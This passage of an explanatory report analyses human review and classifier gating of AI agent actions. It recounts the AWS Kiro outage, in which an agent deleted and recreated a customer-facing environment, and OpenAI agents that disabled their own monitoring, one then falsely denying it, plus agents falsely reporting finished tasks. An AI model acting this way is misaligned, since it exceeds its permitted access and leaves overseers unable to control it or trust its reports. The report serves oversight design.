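| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The last row is worrying because a single reviewer with 100 requests a day would pass the fiftieth around the middle of the shift.

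Reviewing more actions doesn't help much. Suppose the company sent 20% of actions to reviewers, including every harmful one. If reviewers caught 60% of the harmful actions, they would stop 1.2 a day instead of 1.1. The company would pay for 15 more hours of review each day to stop roughly one extra harmful action every eight days. If the heavier workload pushed the catch rate below 54%, reviewers would stop fewer harmful actions than before.

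Reviewers may also spend less than three minutes on each review. Participants in Yan's first group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, 100 reviews would take 13 minutes, and the company would save nearly five hours but get much less scrutiny.

The company could instead let the classifier block actions by itself. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, each day it would stop about 1.7 of the two harmful actions and block about eight legitimate ones. That looks much better than the human results, but Anthropic designed and tested the classifier for coding, and it might do worse at judging a tenant's repair or a customer's refund. It also couldn't replace the human overseers Article 14 requires for high-risk systems.

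The calculation treats all harmful actions as equal. A reviewer who misses two wrong plumber bookings but stops the deletion of the tenant database has done a good job. Reviewers would therefore probably make better use of five hours if they received only the most serious actions, with enough time to examine each one, than if they reviewed a random 5%.

### The AWS outage and Kiro

Sometimes a harmful action never reaches a second reviewer. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper's sources said the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and that the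 engineers didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon disputes this account. It says the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that a person or any other tool could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both versions of the December outage.

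The two explanations are compatible. An engineer with excessive permissions passed them on to an agent, which used them. Correct access settings would have prevented the deletion without human review. A second approver might also have prevented it, since "delete and recreate the environment" is easier to recognise as dangerous than most commands. But Anthropic's testers also approved clearly dangerous commands, so a second approver could have approved this one too.

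Amazon told the press that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. At launch, though, the default let the agent edit files without step-by-step approval. Whichever default applied, it didn't prevent the outage. The engineer using Kiro normally answers its requests, and in this case that engineer also had too much access.

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that AWS hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The change brought AWS's own practice closer to what it recommends to customers. The Agentic AI Lens, which has detailed approval rules, was probably published after the outage, so the engineers probably couldn't have consulted it.

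Amazon's retail business had a similar dispute in March 2026. An internal note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor in recent outages, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. If the note was right, Amazon was still working out safeguards for its own use of AI while advising other companies on agents.

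### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

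These cases differ from the Kiro outage because the agents interpreted people's instructions too broadly. Anthropic found a similar problem in most of its classifier's mistakes. The classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

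An approval needs to name the action it covers. AWS's advice to limit standing approvals to a specific command or resource would help. Changes to monitoring should also always require explicit approval, and the agent shouldn't have the access to make them alone. Otherwise it could remove the evidence that reviewers and investigators depend on.

The false denial shows why reviewers shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its work. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week laboratory study, also describes agents that reported completing tasks when they hadn't. Logs from a separate system are better evidence, provided the agent can't alter them.

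Monitoring can catch problems that approval gates miss. OpenAI has described a monitor that follows an agent's whole session, looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. A reviewer who sees one request at a time could easily miss a series of steps that are harmless individually but dangerous together. But after a pause, the user still has to decide whether to let the agent continue, and may be as tired or hurried as any other reviewer.
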